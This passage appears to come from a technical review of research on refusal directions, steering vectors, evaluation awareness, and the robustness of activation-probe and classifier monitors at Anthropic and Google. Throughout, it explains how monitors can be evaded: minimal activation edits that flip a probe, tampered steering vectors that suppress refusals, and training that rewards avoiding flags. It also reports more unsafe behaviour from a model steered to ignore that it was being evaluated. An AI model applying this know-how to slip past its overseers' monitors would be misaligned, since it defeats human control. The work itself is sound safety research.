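| BBH (reasoning problems) | 63.2 | 83.3 | 62.6 | 0.9 | 61.0 | 37.9 |
| WildChat (real conversations) | 14.8 | 62.1 | 37.5 | 0.2 | 7.6 | 0.9 |

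On harmful requests, telling the model that the conversation was an evaluation had more than twice the effect of steering. Telling it that the conversation was *not* an evaluation almost eliminated the sign everywhere, which steering failed to do on TruthfulQA and BBH. But telling the model that it was in deployment had less effect than steering it towards deployment, possibly because a company can also evaluate a deployed model.

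This comparison somewhat favours the prompts. When a prompt includes "this is an evaluation", the model can add the sign in response to that statement, without recognising anything about the request. Donnelly and colleagues also chose a steering strength that would not harm the model's performance, so the vector may not have reached its maximum effect.

The direction that steered the model best was no better than chance at predicting the sign. Its median AUROC across four benchmarks, measured just before the model began to reason, was 0.485. It reached 0.931 on BBH, but the prompts there begin with one of two words, and that word alone predicts the sign with an AUROC of 0.973. The best of ten probes had a median of 0.661, and the best of the other methods reached 0.717.

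Heidari and colleagues derived their direction in the same way, and it separated benchmark questions from real conversations reasonably well. But their labels recorded where each prompt came from, while the section sign is meant to show whether the model recognised a test. A probe may distinguish the two sources of prompts without detecting that recognition. The predictions may also have been poor because Donnelly and colleagues fitted their probes on the original model, and the extra training may have changed the relevant directions.

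The sign is also an imperfect label. It appeared mainly on prompts that the original model had described as resembling test questions (a correlation of 0.42), and it correlated slightly negatively (−0.09) with remarks that someone was trying to evaluate the model. This helps explain why the sign appeared on nearly all TruthfulQA prompts but few HarmBench prompts. The experiments therefore provide more evidence about recognising exam questions than about recognising safety tests.

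### Does any edit fully overturn these judgments?

Removing one direction often removes a model's decision to refuse. The nearest equivalent for other judgments is Feldhus and colleagues' steering of ratings, which pushed almost every item to the top of the scale. But it required vectors at many components, and it did not carry over from yes-or-no answers to ratings. Most of the other strong results concern a bias in a judgment rather than the judgment itself. When Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the length direction, the judges stopped favouring longer answers but could still compare answers.

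The evidence is also less complete than for refusal. Most of these studies add vectors and few remove a direction, so they rarely show that a verdict depends on a single direction. They therefore don't justify saying that one direction can "fully overturn" the verdicts of judge models in general, or a model's recognition of tests.

A partial effect can still cause harm, because developers often use scores to choose between answers of similar quality. An unfavourable cue lowers the scores Llama 3.1 8B gives by 0.85 points on average. If a judge would otherwise score two answers 6.0 and 5.5, lowering the first score by that amount makes the worse answer win. If developers also use those scores as a reward in training, the model being trained learns from the worse answer.

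## Who could push a model along such a direction?

In nearly all experiments so far, researchers changed a model's behaviour by editing its activations or weights. Few people who deal with a model in ordinary use can do that, and those who can differ in what else they control. The table lists five parties and one process that could move a model along a refusal direction or a direction that a monitor reads.

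| Party or process | What it can change | Safeguards that remain | Who is exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holder of open or stolen weights | Weights, activations, system prompt and any monitor that comes with the model | None on the holder's own copy | Anyone the holder uses the model against |
| Insider or intruder in the serving system | Activations or weights, and perhaps the monitors | Monitors and approvals on systems this person can't reach | The service's users and third parties |
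| User who can send only text | The input | All of them | Mainly third parties |
| Supplier of a tampered component | That component, before the developer installs it | The developer's own tests and monitors | The developer and everyone who uses the product |
| Developer who steers for harmless reasons | Activations, often on every request | All of them, but refusals may be weaker than the developer believes | The service's users and third parties |
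| Training process that rewards a model for not being flagged | The weights, a little at a time | Monitors that play no part in the reward | The developer and anyone who relies on the monitor |

How much an intruder can do depends on how the operator has divided up the system. An intruder who can edit activations but can't alter a separate monitor still has to get past it. If they can change both, they have almost as much power as someone who has stolen the weights, and the tampered model is also answering the operator's real users.

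A supplier doesn't need access to the running system, because the developer installs the tampered component. A steering vector is a list of numbers, so one labelled "more concise" looks much the same whether or not it also suppresses refusals. The developer has to run the model with the vector to find out.

Training can push a model along such a direction without an attacker. Suppose a developer lowers the reward whenever a monitor flags an answer. Training then reinforces any change to the weights that reduces the number of flags. Some of these changes improve the model's behaviour, but others earn the same reward by shifting its activations to where the monitor classifies them as safe, without changing the behaviour.

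### Why white-box access matters so much

Anyone who holds a model's weights also decides what software runs around them. That person can leave out the system prompt, retrain the model to comply, or not run the monitor, so even a monitor that could withstand every possible edit to the activations would not stop them. Few people need the skill to edit a model, since one person can publish the edited weights for everyone else. The edited models in Llorente-Saguer's study of harmfulness directions had been published this way.

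A monitor's robustness therefore matters mainly when the operator controls the monitor but someone or something else can influence the activations, as with an intruder who has limited access, a tampered component, or training against the monitor. A developer who releases weights can't rely on a monitor in the same way, because it protects only the people who keep it switched on.

Outsiders have far fewer options with a closed model. Goyal and Daumé point out in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* that steering requires white-box access, so people without it have to rely on prompts.

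### What text can reach

A user who can send only text can produce only those activations that some input produces. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, asked whether steering ever leads to one of them. Let $F(s)$ be the activation that a model computes at a given layer at the end of prompt $s$. In simplified form, text can reproduce a steered activation if some other prompt $s'$ satisfies

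$$F(s') = F(s) + \alpha\mathbf{v}$$

They prove that, under realistic assumptions about how developers initialise and train a model, the probability of such a match is zero. A model with a limited context window accepts a finite number of prompts, so its prompts can reach only finitely many points in a continuous space. A shift by a random vector will almost certainly miss them all. A difference-in-means vector needs a separate proof because it is computed from the model's own activations rather than chosen at random. For these vectors, a match would require a coincidence among the weights that has zero probability under random initialisation, and ordinary training keeps that probability at zero.

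The proof concerns exact matches, which an attacker doesn't need. It would apply equally to a steering vector a million times shorter, which would have no visible effect on the model. So even if no prompt produces a certain activation, some prompt may still produce the same behaviour. Mishra and colleagues leave near matches to future work, and their proof does not cover the rounding in heavily compressed models.

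Their experiments used three small models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. For each position in a prompt, they searched the whole vocabulary for the token whose activation came closest to a given activation. The search recovered the original prompt exactly from ordinary activations, but with steered activations it found no match even at the first token. The nearest tokens mostly spelled out the original prompt, and the model responded to that prompt as usual. They also tried a known text attack at increasing strengths. As the attack succeeded more often, the activations moved further from the steered ones.

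This suggests that the text attack and the edit work differently, but the distance combines differences across all the activation's dimensions. A prompt could match a steered activation along the refusal direction and differ from it in every other direction. In Arditi and colleagues' experiment with Qwen 1.8B, a string of text shifted the activations along the refusal direction to about where harmless requests lie. Some text attacks therefore seem to act through the refusal direction, even if they never reproduce what an edit does to the rest of the activation.

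Testing a model against text attacks can't replace testing it against steering. Mishra and colleagues compared a simple text attack with steering on several models, and counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no stock refusal phrase. On Llama 3 8B, the text attack succeeded on 93% of harmful requests and steering on 99%. On a version that developers had trained to withstand disturbances to its activations, the text attack never succeeded, but steering still worked on 91%. A developer who offers only a text interface could reasonably regard this version as much safer, but the training provides little protection against steering if the weights are released.

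The same gap complicates tests in which a developer steers its own model. Mishra and colleagues cite an Anthropic report on a Claude model that gave almost no unsafe responses in standard tests. When Anthropic steered the model to suppress its awareness of being evaluated, unsafe behaviour increased, with a misalignment rate of 8% in one trial. The model might behave this way if it believed a situation was real. But the steering may also have caused an internal state that no conversation would produce, and we can't tell which explanation is right from the result alone.

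### Harmless steering can weaken refusals

Developers sometimes steer a model to change its style or output format without the expense of retraining it. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested how steering affects safety. They steered six open models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, towards or away from nine traits such as sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), openness and self-awareness. None of the traits was explicitly about refusal. They then sent the models harmful requests, both as written and with two simple text attacks.

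Depending on the trait, steering raised the attack success rate by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. (Li and colleagues write "57%" and "50%", but they calculate the change by subtracting one success rate from another.) The change was usually under 15 points when the requests contained no text attack, and often over 30 when they did.

A trait's name was a poor predictor of how steering towards it would affect the attacks. Steering towards sycophancy made them more successful, as one might expect, but steering towards coordination with other AI systems made them less successful. A lower success rate wasn't always an improvement. Steering towards opposition to LGBTQ rights reduced the success rate but also made Qwen models refuse many more harmless requests.

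*Steering Externalities* examines a more typical commercial case. The developer steers the model to be more compliant or to answer in JSON, a standard data format, and derives the steering vectors only from harmless examples. The attacker can't see or change the steering and sends only text.

Both vectors did what the developer wanted, but they also made the models answer more harmful requests. Compliance steering reduced refusals of harmless requests in all three models tested, and JSON steering increased the share of valid JSON, for example from 61% to 74% in Llama 2 7B. In Llama 3 8B, compliance steering reduced refusals of harmless requests only from 2% to 0%, but raised attack success from 2% to 38.5%, even without a text attack. In Llama 2 7B, JSON steering raised attack success from 0% to 11.5%. This increase is weaker evidence of an effect specific to the JSON vector, because random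 steering in *The Rogue Scalpel* produced increases of up to 13 points.

Steering also made text attacks more effective, so attackers benefited from an edit to the activations that they could not have made themselves. One automated attack succeeded on 77% of harmful requests to the original Llama 2 7B, on 95% after compliance steering and on about 89% after JSON steering. Two other attacks improved by 4 to 14 points, but the researchers tested these on only 50 requests, so the smallest improvement was two extra successes.

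To explain these results, *Steering Externalities* reports that compliance steering moved 60.8% of harmful prompts across the boundary between harmful and harmless prompts inside Llama 3 8B, and JSON steering moved 58.2%. However, the researchers drew this boundary on a two-dimensional map of the activations, and they describe the boundary as only illustrative. They made the map with t-SNE, which keeps close neighbours together but distorts larger distances.

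On a separate set of harmful requests, compliance steering reduced the same model's refusal rate from 86% to 30%, while JSON steering reduced it only to 83%. Yet the two vectors moved nearly the same share of prompts across the boundary, so crossing it is evidently a poor predictor of whether the model will refuse.

The study also found that steering changed the model's predictions most in the first few tokens of an answer, where the model either begins a refusal or does not. Once it has begun an answer without refusing, it tends to continue without refusing.

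### Does overlap with the refusal direction explain it?

Li and colleagues propose that steering with a vector $\mathbf{v}$ for an unrelated trait can also strengthen or weaken refusal, because $\mathbf{v}$ may point partly along the refusal direction $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ or against it. Adding $\alpha\mathbf{v}$ moves every activation by $\alpha\,\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert\cos(\mathbf{v}, \hat{\mathbf{r}})$ along $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$, so a small overlap can matter if the vector is long. With $\alpha = 1$, a vector of length 50 whose cosine with the refusal direction is −0.1 moves every activation 5 units against that direction.

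The first evidence for this account is a correlation between the cosine of each trait's vector and how quickly attack success rose as Li and colleagues steered each model more strongly along that vector. Under one of the two text attacks, the cosine explained at least 85% of the variation between traits in five of the six models. In the smallest model, Qwen2.5 3B, it explained only 2% under that attack, but 66% without an attack and 88% under the other attack.

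This correlation is based on only nine traits per model, and the traits fall into two groups, one pointing towards refusal and one away from it. A straight line through two groups can fit well even if the cosine predicts little within either. Still, the relationship holds across several models and conditions, so the cosine is useful for identifying vectors that are likely to cause trouble.

Removing the overlap from the vector before steering reduced the change in attack success by only about 15 to 25% in the five larger models. If the overlap caused the whole effect, removing it should have eliminated the change. *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026) reports a similar result in three models, where removing the overlap undid between 13% and 45% of the average increase. Removing a different direction, found by optimisation, brought attack success close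 to its original level or below it.

The cosine could predict the effect well but account for only a small part of it if vectors that oppose the standard refusal direction also tend to oppose other directions that affect refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues found several such directions in each model they studied. Later layers may also recreate the overlap after someone removes it. Li and colleagues suggest both explanations, but their experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

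Overlap also implies that if a vector makes a model less safe by pointing away from refusal, reversing its sign should make the model safer. Li and Kasneci steered three models towards and away from corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), power-seeking and self-awareness. The table gives the change in attack success, in percentage points, averaged over the three traits and seven conditions: one with plain harmful requests and six with text attacks.

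| Model | Steered away from the trait | Steered towards the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | −11.5 | +14.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | −5.7 | +25.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +9.0 | +23.9 |

The results for the two Qwen models fit the overlap account, but Llama 3.1 8B became less safe when steered in either direction. Its attack success rate without steering was only 1.5%, which left little room for a decrease but doesn't explain an increase of nine points. Part of the effect in this model may be general disruption, which random vectors also cause. Overlap with the refusal direction is probably one cause of the damage, but a developer can't assume that a vector with no overlap is safe.

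### Ordinary safety tests can miss the damage

A steered model can be much easier to attack even if it still refuses plainly worded harmful requests. Goyal and Daumé studied steering meant to reduce over-refusal, a change many developers would want. They used five methods on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and designed the vectors to leave refusals of harmful requests intact.

On plain harmful requests, the models' answers mostly stayed safe after steering. Llama Guard 2 rated 97% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers safe before steering and 87 to 98% afterwards, depending on the method. When the researchers added text attacks to the requests, the share of safe answers fell from 55% before steering to between 25% and 36% afterwards. In the other three models, the share of safe answers under attack fell by 5 to 18 percentage points.

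A toy example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model refuses whenever a score is positive, and a plain harmful request scores +3. A text attack that makes the request look more innocent lowers the score to +0.5, so the model still refuses. If steering lowers every score by 1, the plain request scores +2 and the disguised one −0.5, so the model refuses the first but answers the second. The activations that Goyal and Daumé measured are consistent with this explanation, because harmful requests with attack text lay much closer to harmless requests than plain harmful ones did.

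Tests of general ability would not reveal the problem either. In Goyal and Daumé's experiments, scores for general knowledge and mathematics mostly stayed about the same. *STEERINGSAFETY* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) measured the side effects of five steering methods across seven areas, including bias, honesty and social behaviour. Reasoning scores barely changed, while social behaviours such as sycophancy were among the most affected.

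The side effects also varied between models. Steering intended to reduce hallucinations moved Gemma 2 2B's political answers to the left and Llama 3.1 8B's to the right. It also made Llama 3.1 8B more biased and more willing to answer harmful requests, even when Siu and colleagues applied the vector only to selected inputs. So a developer who has tested a vector on one model needs to repeat the safety tests, including those with text attacks, on any other model it is used with.

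## How robust are monitors and classifiers built on these models?

Developers can add monitors to catch what a model fails to refuse. Many monitors are language models or read a language model's activations, so they may have single-direction vulnerabilities too. Their robustness depends mostly on what access an attacker has. An attacker who can edit the activations that a linear probe reads can change its output, and can calculate the necessary edit from the probe's weights. Getting past a monitor is much harder for users who can send only text. One of Anthropic's systems had a single serious failure in over 1,700 hours of paid attacks, though those attacks covered a narrow range of harms.

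### The shortest shift that changes a probe's output

Suppose a linear probe flags a request whenever its score $s = \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b$ is positive. Adding a vector $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ to the activation changes the score by $\mathbf{w} \cdot \boldsymbol{\delta}$. For a given length, this change is largest when $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ points along $\mathbf{w}$ or directly against it. The shortest shift that brings the score to zero therefore has length

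$$d_{\min} = \frac{|\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b|}{\lVert \mathbf{w} \rVert}$$

This length is the probe's margin for that activation. Every linear probe is most sensitive to changes in one direction, that of its own weights. This follows from the formula and would be equally true of a probe that detects French, so it is not evidence of how the model represents harm.

The toy readout from the first section, $0.8x + 0.6y - 2$, can serve as a probe. Its weights have length one and the harmful request at (3, 1) scores +1.0, so the margin is 1.0. A shift of that length against the weights moves the request to (2.2, 0.4), where the score is zero, and any further shift in that direction changes the label. A shift along the first coordinate alone would need a length of 1.25 to bring the score to zero. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, a random shift would typically have to be about 64 times as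 long as the margin, and half of all random shifts would raise the score.

Adding a second probe helps less than one might expect. Let it flag a request whenever $0.6x - 0.8y - 0.5$ is positive. Its weights are perpendicular to the first probe's, and the request at (3, 1) scores +0.5. If the operator flags anything that either probe flags, an editor has to flip both. The two shifts are perpendicular, so their combined length is

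$$\sqrt{1.0^2 + 0.5^2} \approx 1.12$$

which takes the request to (1.9, 0.8). The second probe has made the necessary edit only 12% longer. With $k$ perpendicular probes of equal margin $m$, the length is $m\sqrt{k}$, so even 100 probes make it only ten times longer.

A second probe adds less protection when its weights overlap with the first's. If the cosine between these two probes' weights were 0.5 or more, the shift that flips the first would also flip the second. Flagging a request only when both probes agree also weakens the monitor, because a shift of 0.5 is then enough to evade it.

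Non-linear classifiers share some of this vulnerability. Near any given activation, a smooth classifier is roughly linear, so it has a direction to which it is most sensitive. But that direction can change from one request to the next, so a single fixed edit may not work on all of them.

### Why the margin says little about text

Changing a probe's output requires moving the activation at least as far as the margin. That distance is the only obstacle for someone who can set activations directly, but it hardly matters for someone who writes text, because rewording a sentence can move an activation a long way in many directions at once. A request with a large margin may have a paraphrase on the other side of the boundary, while a request with a tiny margin may have none, since most points in the space correspond to no prompt. The developer can't tell which is the case from the probe's weights,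 so they have to test the probe with actual text.

An edit at a later layer than the one the probe reads doesn't change the probe's score for the prompt. It can affect the probe only through the tokens the model then writes.

### Which monitors fail together with the model

A probe on the protected model reuses activations the model already computes, so it adds very little computation. But anything that changes those activations, such as a tampered steering vector, can weaken the model's refusals and the probe at the same time. A guard model or judge model runs separately and reads only text. It has sensitive directions too, as the experiments on judges showed, but an edit to the protected model doesn't change them.

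| Monitor | Edit to the protected model's activations | Fine-tuning of the protected model | Misleading text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the protected model | Can fail together with refusal | Can fail until the developer refits it | Can fail together with refusal |
| Guard or judge on a separate model | Keeps working | Keeps working if the new answers resemble its training data | Can fail, sometimes on the same text as the protected model |
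| Probe and separate model combined | Depends on how the system combines them | Depends on how the system combines them | Fails if both misread the text, or if the probe never passes it on |

A separate guard model is not necessarily independent of the model it protects. Companies often fine-tune the guard from the same model family, and models with similar training may well misread the same text. Anthropic has published the most relevant evidence on how often this happens.

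### Anthropic's combined system

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes classifiers that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic generates their training data from a constitution, which is a set of written rules. An earlier version judged requests and answers separately. The new one judges each answer together with the request and adds a linear probe that reads every layer of the protected model.

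The probe has to decide while the model is still writing, but its training labels apply only to whole exchanges. Suppose two exchanges open with the same harmless sentences and only one of them later turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe's estimate for the shared opening towards 50%. The researchers therefore average the score over 16 tokens, and weight the training penalty at each position $t$ by

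$$a_t = \frac{\exp(\bar{z}_t / \tau)}{\sum_{t'} \exp(\bar{z}_{t'} / \tau)}$$

where $\bar{z}_t$ is the averaged score and $\tau$ sets how strongly the highest scores dominate. Positions that look harmless receive almost no weight, so the probe can treat the opening as harmless without a penalty. A confident false alarm in a harmless exchange receives a large weight, and training corrects it.

Cunningham and colleagues compared the probe with two separate classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers, people the company invites to attack its system. None of these red-teamers' exchanges were in the training data. When the probe and both classifiers were set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, about 1.4% of attacks got past the probe. That was fewer than got past the smaller classifier and slightly more than got past the larger one, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5. The probe flagged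 harmless scientific requests more often, but it needs far less computation. The researchers estimate that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about eight billion for a separate classifier with four billion parameters.

Averaging the scores of the probe and the larger classifier worked better than using either alone or combining the two separate classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues attribute this to the probe's errors being more independent of the larger classifier's. The probe and the larger classifier ranked the attacks less similarly than the two separate classifiers did, even though all three learned from the same kind of data.

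This is encouraging but limited evidence of independence. The comparison involves only three classifiers, and one would expect the two separate ones to agree, since they came from the same training process. The correlation also covers all the attacks, including those that every classifier caught. The combination let fewer attacks through, which is more direct evidence. The researchers chose the best mixture for each pair on the test data, which slightly inflates the result, but equal weights did almost as well for the probe and the larger classifier.

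In the final system, the probe scores every exchange and sends suspicious ones to the Haiku 4.5 classifier. The decision then depends on a weighted sum of the two scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe's and 45% on the classifier's. For a month, Anthropic ran this system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic without letting it block anything. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05% of all traffic.

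The table compares four versions attacked by red-teamers. An attack counts as a serious vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight test questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| System | Relative computing cost | Attack attempts | Serious vulnerabilities | Per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
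| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 |

The large fall in cost is certain, but the improvement in robustness is less certain because the last figure is based on a single serious vulnerability. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average, but one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The systems also protected different models, and Anthropic changed the rewards and some of the questions between campaigns.

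The counts in the table probably understate what a well-equipped attacker could find, because bounty hunters may not be the strongest attackers. With substantial effort and automated tools, experts outside the bounty programme found attacks on the third system that worked across all kinds of target question. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company has since met its goal of building an automated internal method that finds at least as much as all its bounty participants together.

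The design also limits how much the second classifier can help. The probe alone decides the 94.5% of traffic that it doesn't pass on, so the classifier never checks a harmful exchange that the probe scores very low. Lowering the threshold for passing exchanges on reduces this risk. In the toy example, lowering it from 0 to −1 raises the margin of the request at (3, 1) from 1.0 to 2.0, but it also sends more harmless requests to the second classifier, which takes more compute to run. Even when an exchange is passed on, a very low probe score can cancel a high classifier score in the weighted sum. An intruder who could edit the protected model's activations would therefore need to defeat only the probe. The red-teamers could send only text, so their results don't measure that risk.

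### Gemini probes on unfamiliar inputs

A monitor can also fail without a deliberate attack on its weak direction, because real inputs differ from its training data. Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied this in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). Their probes use activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which are hard to identify because defenders ask very similar questions.

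The researchers trained most of the probes on short prompts and conversations with several turns, then tested them on other kinds of input, including prompts of about 900,000 tokens. The table gives the percentage of attacks that each monitor missed.

| Monitor | Short prompts | Very long prompts | Several turns | Known jailbreaks | Disguised by another model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over all tokens | 14 | 99 | 63 | 70 | 48 |
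| Attention probe | 10 | 88 | 36 | 2 | 43 |
| Probe that the researchers selected | 9 | 3 | 26 | 2 | 42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 9 | 6 | 14 | 9 | 21 |

The linear probe fails on long prompts because it averages scores over all tokens. If the 100 tokens of a harmful request score +4 each and the other 899,900 tokens score −1 each, the average is still about −1. An attention probe learns which tokens to weight more heavily, but with so many tokens, the rest can still outweigh the harmful ones. The selected probe takes such weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest, so the same request scores +4 however long the prompt is.

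Taking the highest score causes false alarms instead, because a long prompt has many more chances to score high by accident. One variant caught every attack in the long prompts but flagged 82% of the harmless prompts. The selected probe flagged only 1.2% of them. Training an attention probe directly on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

Multi-turn conversations remained difficult even though the training data included some. The selected probe still missed 42% of the disguised attacks. Red-teamers have found inputs that probes misclassify, and Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor.

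Their overall ranking makes the probes look better than these miss rates do. It gives a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack, and by that measure the selected probe has an error of 2.6%, against 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The weighting is sensible for a service where attacks are rare, since frequent false alarms would make the service unusable, but the weighted error is not the share of attacks that the probe misses.

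As at Anthropic, combining the two methods worked best. The probe decides alone when its score is very high or very low, and Gemini classifies the uncertain cases. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either method alone, though the uncertainty is wide and the researchers compared these operating points on the test data. Gemini is also the model that the system protects. If an operator used one set of weights for both roles, a change to those weights would affect both the classifier and the protected model. Google has used the findings in deploying probes for its public Gemini services.

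### Does a monitor need more than the refusal direction?

A refusal direction can be used as a monitor by flagging requests that lie far along it. In *AlignTree*, Goren, Katz and Wolf (2026) tested this against a monitor that uses more signals. AlignTree combines the activation's position along the refusal direction at every layer with the outputs of many small classifiers that can draw curved boundaries. A random forest, a vote among 50 small decision trees, turns these signals into one score.

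The researchers also tested versions with some of the signals missing. The table gives attack success rates in percent for malware requests and prompt injection, which uses text to try to get the model to ignore its instructions.

| Model and attack | No monitor | Refusal direction only | Curved classifiers only | Both, with straight boundaries | Full AlignTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, malware | 91 | 89 | 33 | 61 | 4 |
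| Llama 3.1 8B, malware | 9 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| Gemma 3 12B, malware | 24 | 21 | 26 | 8 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, injection | 50 | 52 | 46 | 43 | 41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, injection | 43 | 44 | 20 | 18 | 18 |
| Gemma 3 12B, injection | 50 | 54 | 37 | 29 | 40 |

A monitor using only the refusal direction was hardly better than no monitor in most cases, probably because it tends to miss the attacks that already get past refusal.

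Other signals clearly helped, but the results don't show that they need to be non-linear. Non-linear boundaries made a large difference for malware requests to Qwen and none for prompt injection on Llama, and on Gemma the linear version did better on both attacks. Adding signals also wouldn't fully protect AlignTree from someone who can edit the model. Removing the refusal direction at every layer sets all the readings along it to zero, so only the other classifiers could still distinguish between requests.

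Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, take the opposite approach and use one layer. For each layer, they compute

$$\mathbf{w} \propto S_W^{-1}(\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{unsafe}} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{safe}})$$

where $S_W$ describes how much the activations vary within each class. This is difference-in-means with a correction that gives less weight to noisy dimensions. They choose the layer where this direction separates the classes best and train a linear classifier there, using 500 examples for most tasks.

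Performance was measured with the F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and falls when a classifier misses unsafe prompts or flags safe ones. On small open models, scores exceeded 0.90 in areas such as finance and regulation but fell to the mid-0.70s for social media. For implicit hate speech, scores stayed in the low to mid-0.70s even with the strongest models.

Ermellino and colleagues fit a new direction for every area and every language, so the "single direction" of the title needs some qualification. Their results show that one direction is often enough to separate safe from unsafe prompts within a known area, but not that the same direction works across areas and languages. A developer whose users ask about many areas would need either many such probes or a way to decide which one applies.

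### What a mathematical proof can guarantee

Testing can only show that the attempted attacks failed. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, tried to prove that a guard model catches every activation in a whole region. They trained three classifiers, on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, and collected the final activations for 10,000 toxic texts. They then drew boxes around those activations. If a box runs from $l_i$ to $u_i$ in dimension $i$, the lowest score anywhere inside it is

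$$z_{\min} = \sum_i \min(w_i l_i,\, w_i u_i) + b$$

If the lowest score in the box is above the threshold, the classifier flags every point in the box. In the toy example, a box with x between 2.5 and 3.5 and y between 0.5 and 1.5 has a lowest score of 2.0 + 0.3 − 2 = +0.3, so the probe passes. Widening the range of x to 2–4 reduces the lowest score to −0.1, and the proof fails.

The proof failed for every set of boxes that Kezins and colleagues tried, on all three classifiers. Two facts make this less alarming. First, some of the toxic texts inside the boxes already had scores as low as 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, so any box that contained them had to fail, and an ordinary test would have found the same errors. Second, boxes in high-dimensional spaces have corners far from their centres. In 4,096 dimensions, a box that extends one unit from its centre along each axis has corners 64 units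 away, and probably no text produces the activations there.

The researchers also fitted bell-shaped distributions to the activations and calculated what share of each distribution the classifier would flag. The shares were 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. Lowering BERT's threshold raised its share to 100%, but in a small test the proportion of flagged texts that were toxic fell from 93% to 63%.

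These percentages describe the fitted distributions, which may differ from real texts. At the threshold that gave 80%, the Llama classifier caught all 100 toxic texts in the small test. The researchers had too few examples to estimate correlations between Llama's thousands of dimensions, so they used a distribution that ignores those correlations.

The proofs also cover only the last linear layer. They establish which activations the classifier would flag, but not which activations a text can produce. Like the margin formula, they are most informative about someone who can set activations directly. The same calculation could at least confirm that a probe withstands all activation edits up to a certain length.

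### Does an accurate probe mark a causal direction?

The direction that detects harm best may have little effect on what the model does. Suppose, for example, that harmless requests average (0, 0) and harmful ones (2, 1), and that the model refuses whenever the first coordinate exceeds 1. Within each class, the first coordinate has a variance of 4 and the second has a variance of 0.25. Ermellino and colleagues' formula then gives a direction proportional to (0.5, 4), which lies almost entirely along the second coordinate and so has little effect on refusal. If the variation is bell-shaped, this direction has an AUROC of about 0.94, compared with 0.81 for plain difference-in-means.

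Removing the better detector's direction from the average harmful request leaves the request at about (1.85, −0.23), so the model still refuses. Removing the difference-in-means direction moves the request to (0, 0), and the model complies. The difference-in-means direction is therefore causal, even though it is the less accurate detector.

Plain difference-in-means doesn't always perform best in this comparison. An independent researcher posted experiments on an AI safety forum comparing ways of fitting directions for refusal and sycophancy. Steering along the fitted directions changed the models' behaviour, but removing them sometimes did not. In Gemma 2, removing the difference-in-means direction made refusals three percentage points more common, while removing a direction corrected for other variation within each class reduced them by 17 points. A developer who wants to know whether a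 probe's direction is causal therefore has to run the removal test on that probe.

A monitoring probe can be accurate even if it reads a direction that has no causal effect on the model's output. But someone who can edit the activations can then hide a harmful request from the probe without changing the model's answer. Reading a causal direction is better only if the model needs the information in it to produce the harmful answer, because removing that information would then make the answer worse too. The refusal direction is a bad choice because removing it both hides the request from the probe and makes the model comply.

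### Fine-tuning can break a probe without warning

A probe's weights stay fixed when the developer retrains the underlying model. Suppose retraining moves every activation 1.2 units in the direction opposite to the toy probe's weight vector. All scores fall by 1.2, so harmful requests still score higher than harmless ones and the AUROC stays the same. But the harmful request at (3, 1) now scores −0.2, and the probe no longer flags it. A developer who checks only the AUROC would miss this failure.

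Retraining can also change the direction itself, as it did between the base and chat versions of Gemma 3 in Llorente-Saguer's experiments. A developer can detect both kinds of failure by running a fixed set of labelled exchanges through each new version and counting misses at the deployed threshold.

### How far companies rely on activation monitors

Companies have a growing reason to monitor activations despite these weaknesses. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Unwritten reasoning leaves less evidence for monitors that read only text, and Lindsey says this makes it more urgent to improve methods that inspect activations.

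OpenAI already uses activation probes, but only as the first of several checks on its internal traffic. The later checks, described in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), are a reviewer model, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response. These monitors look for misbehaviour by the model itself, which is a different task from blocking users' requests, so the success rates of Anthropic's and Google's classifiers may not apply to them.

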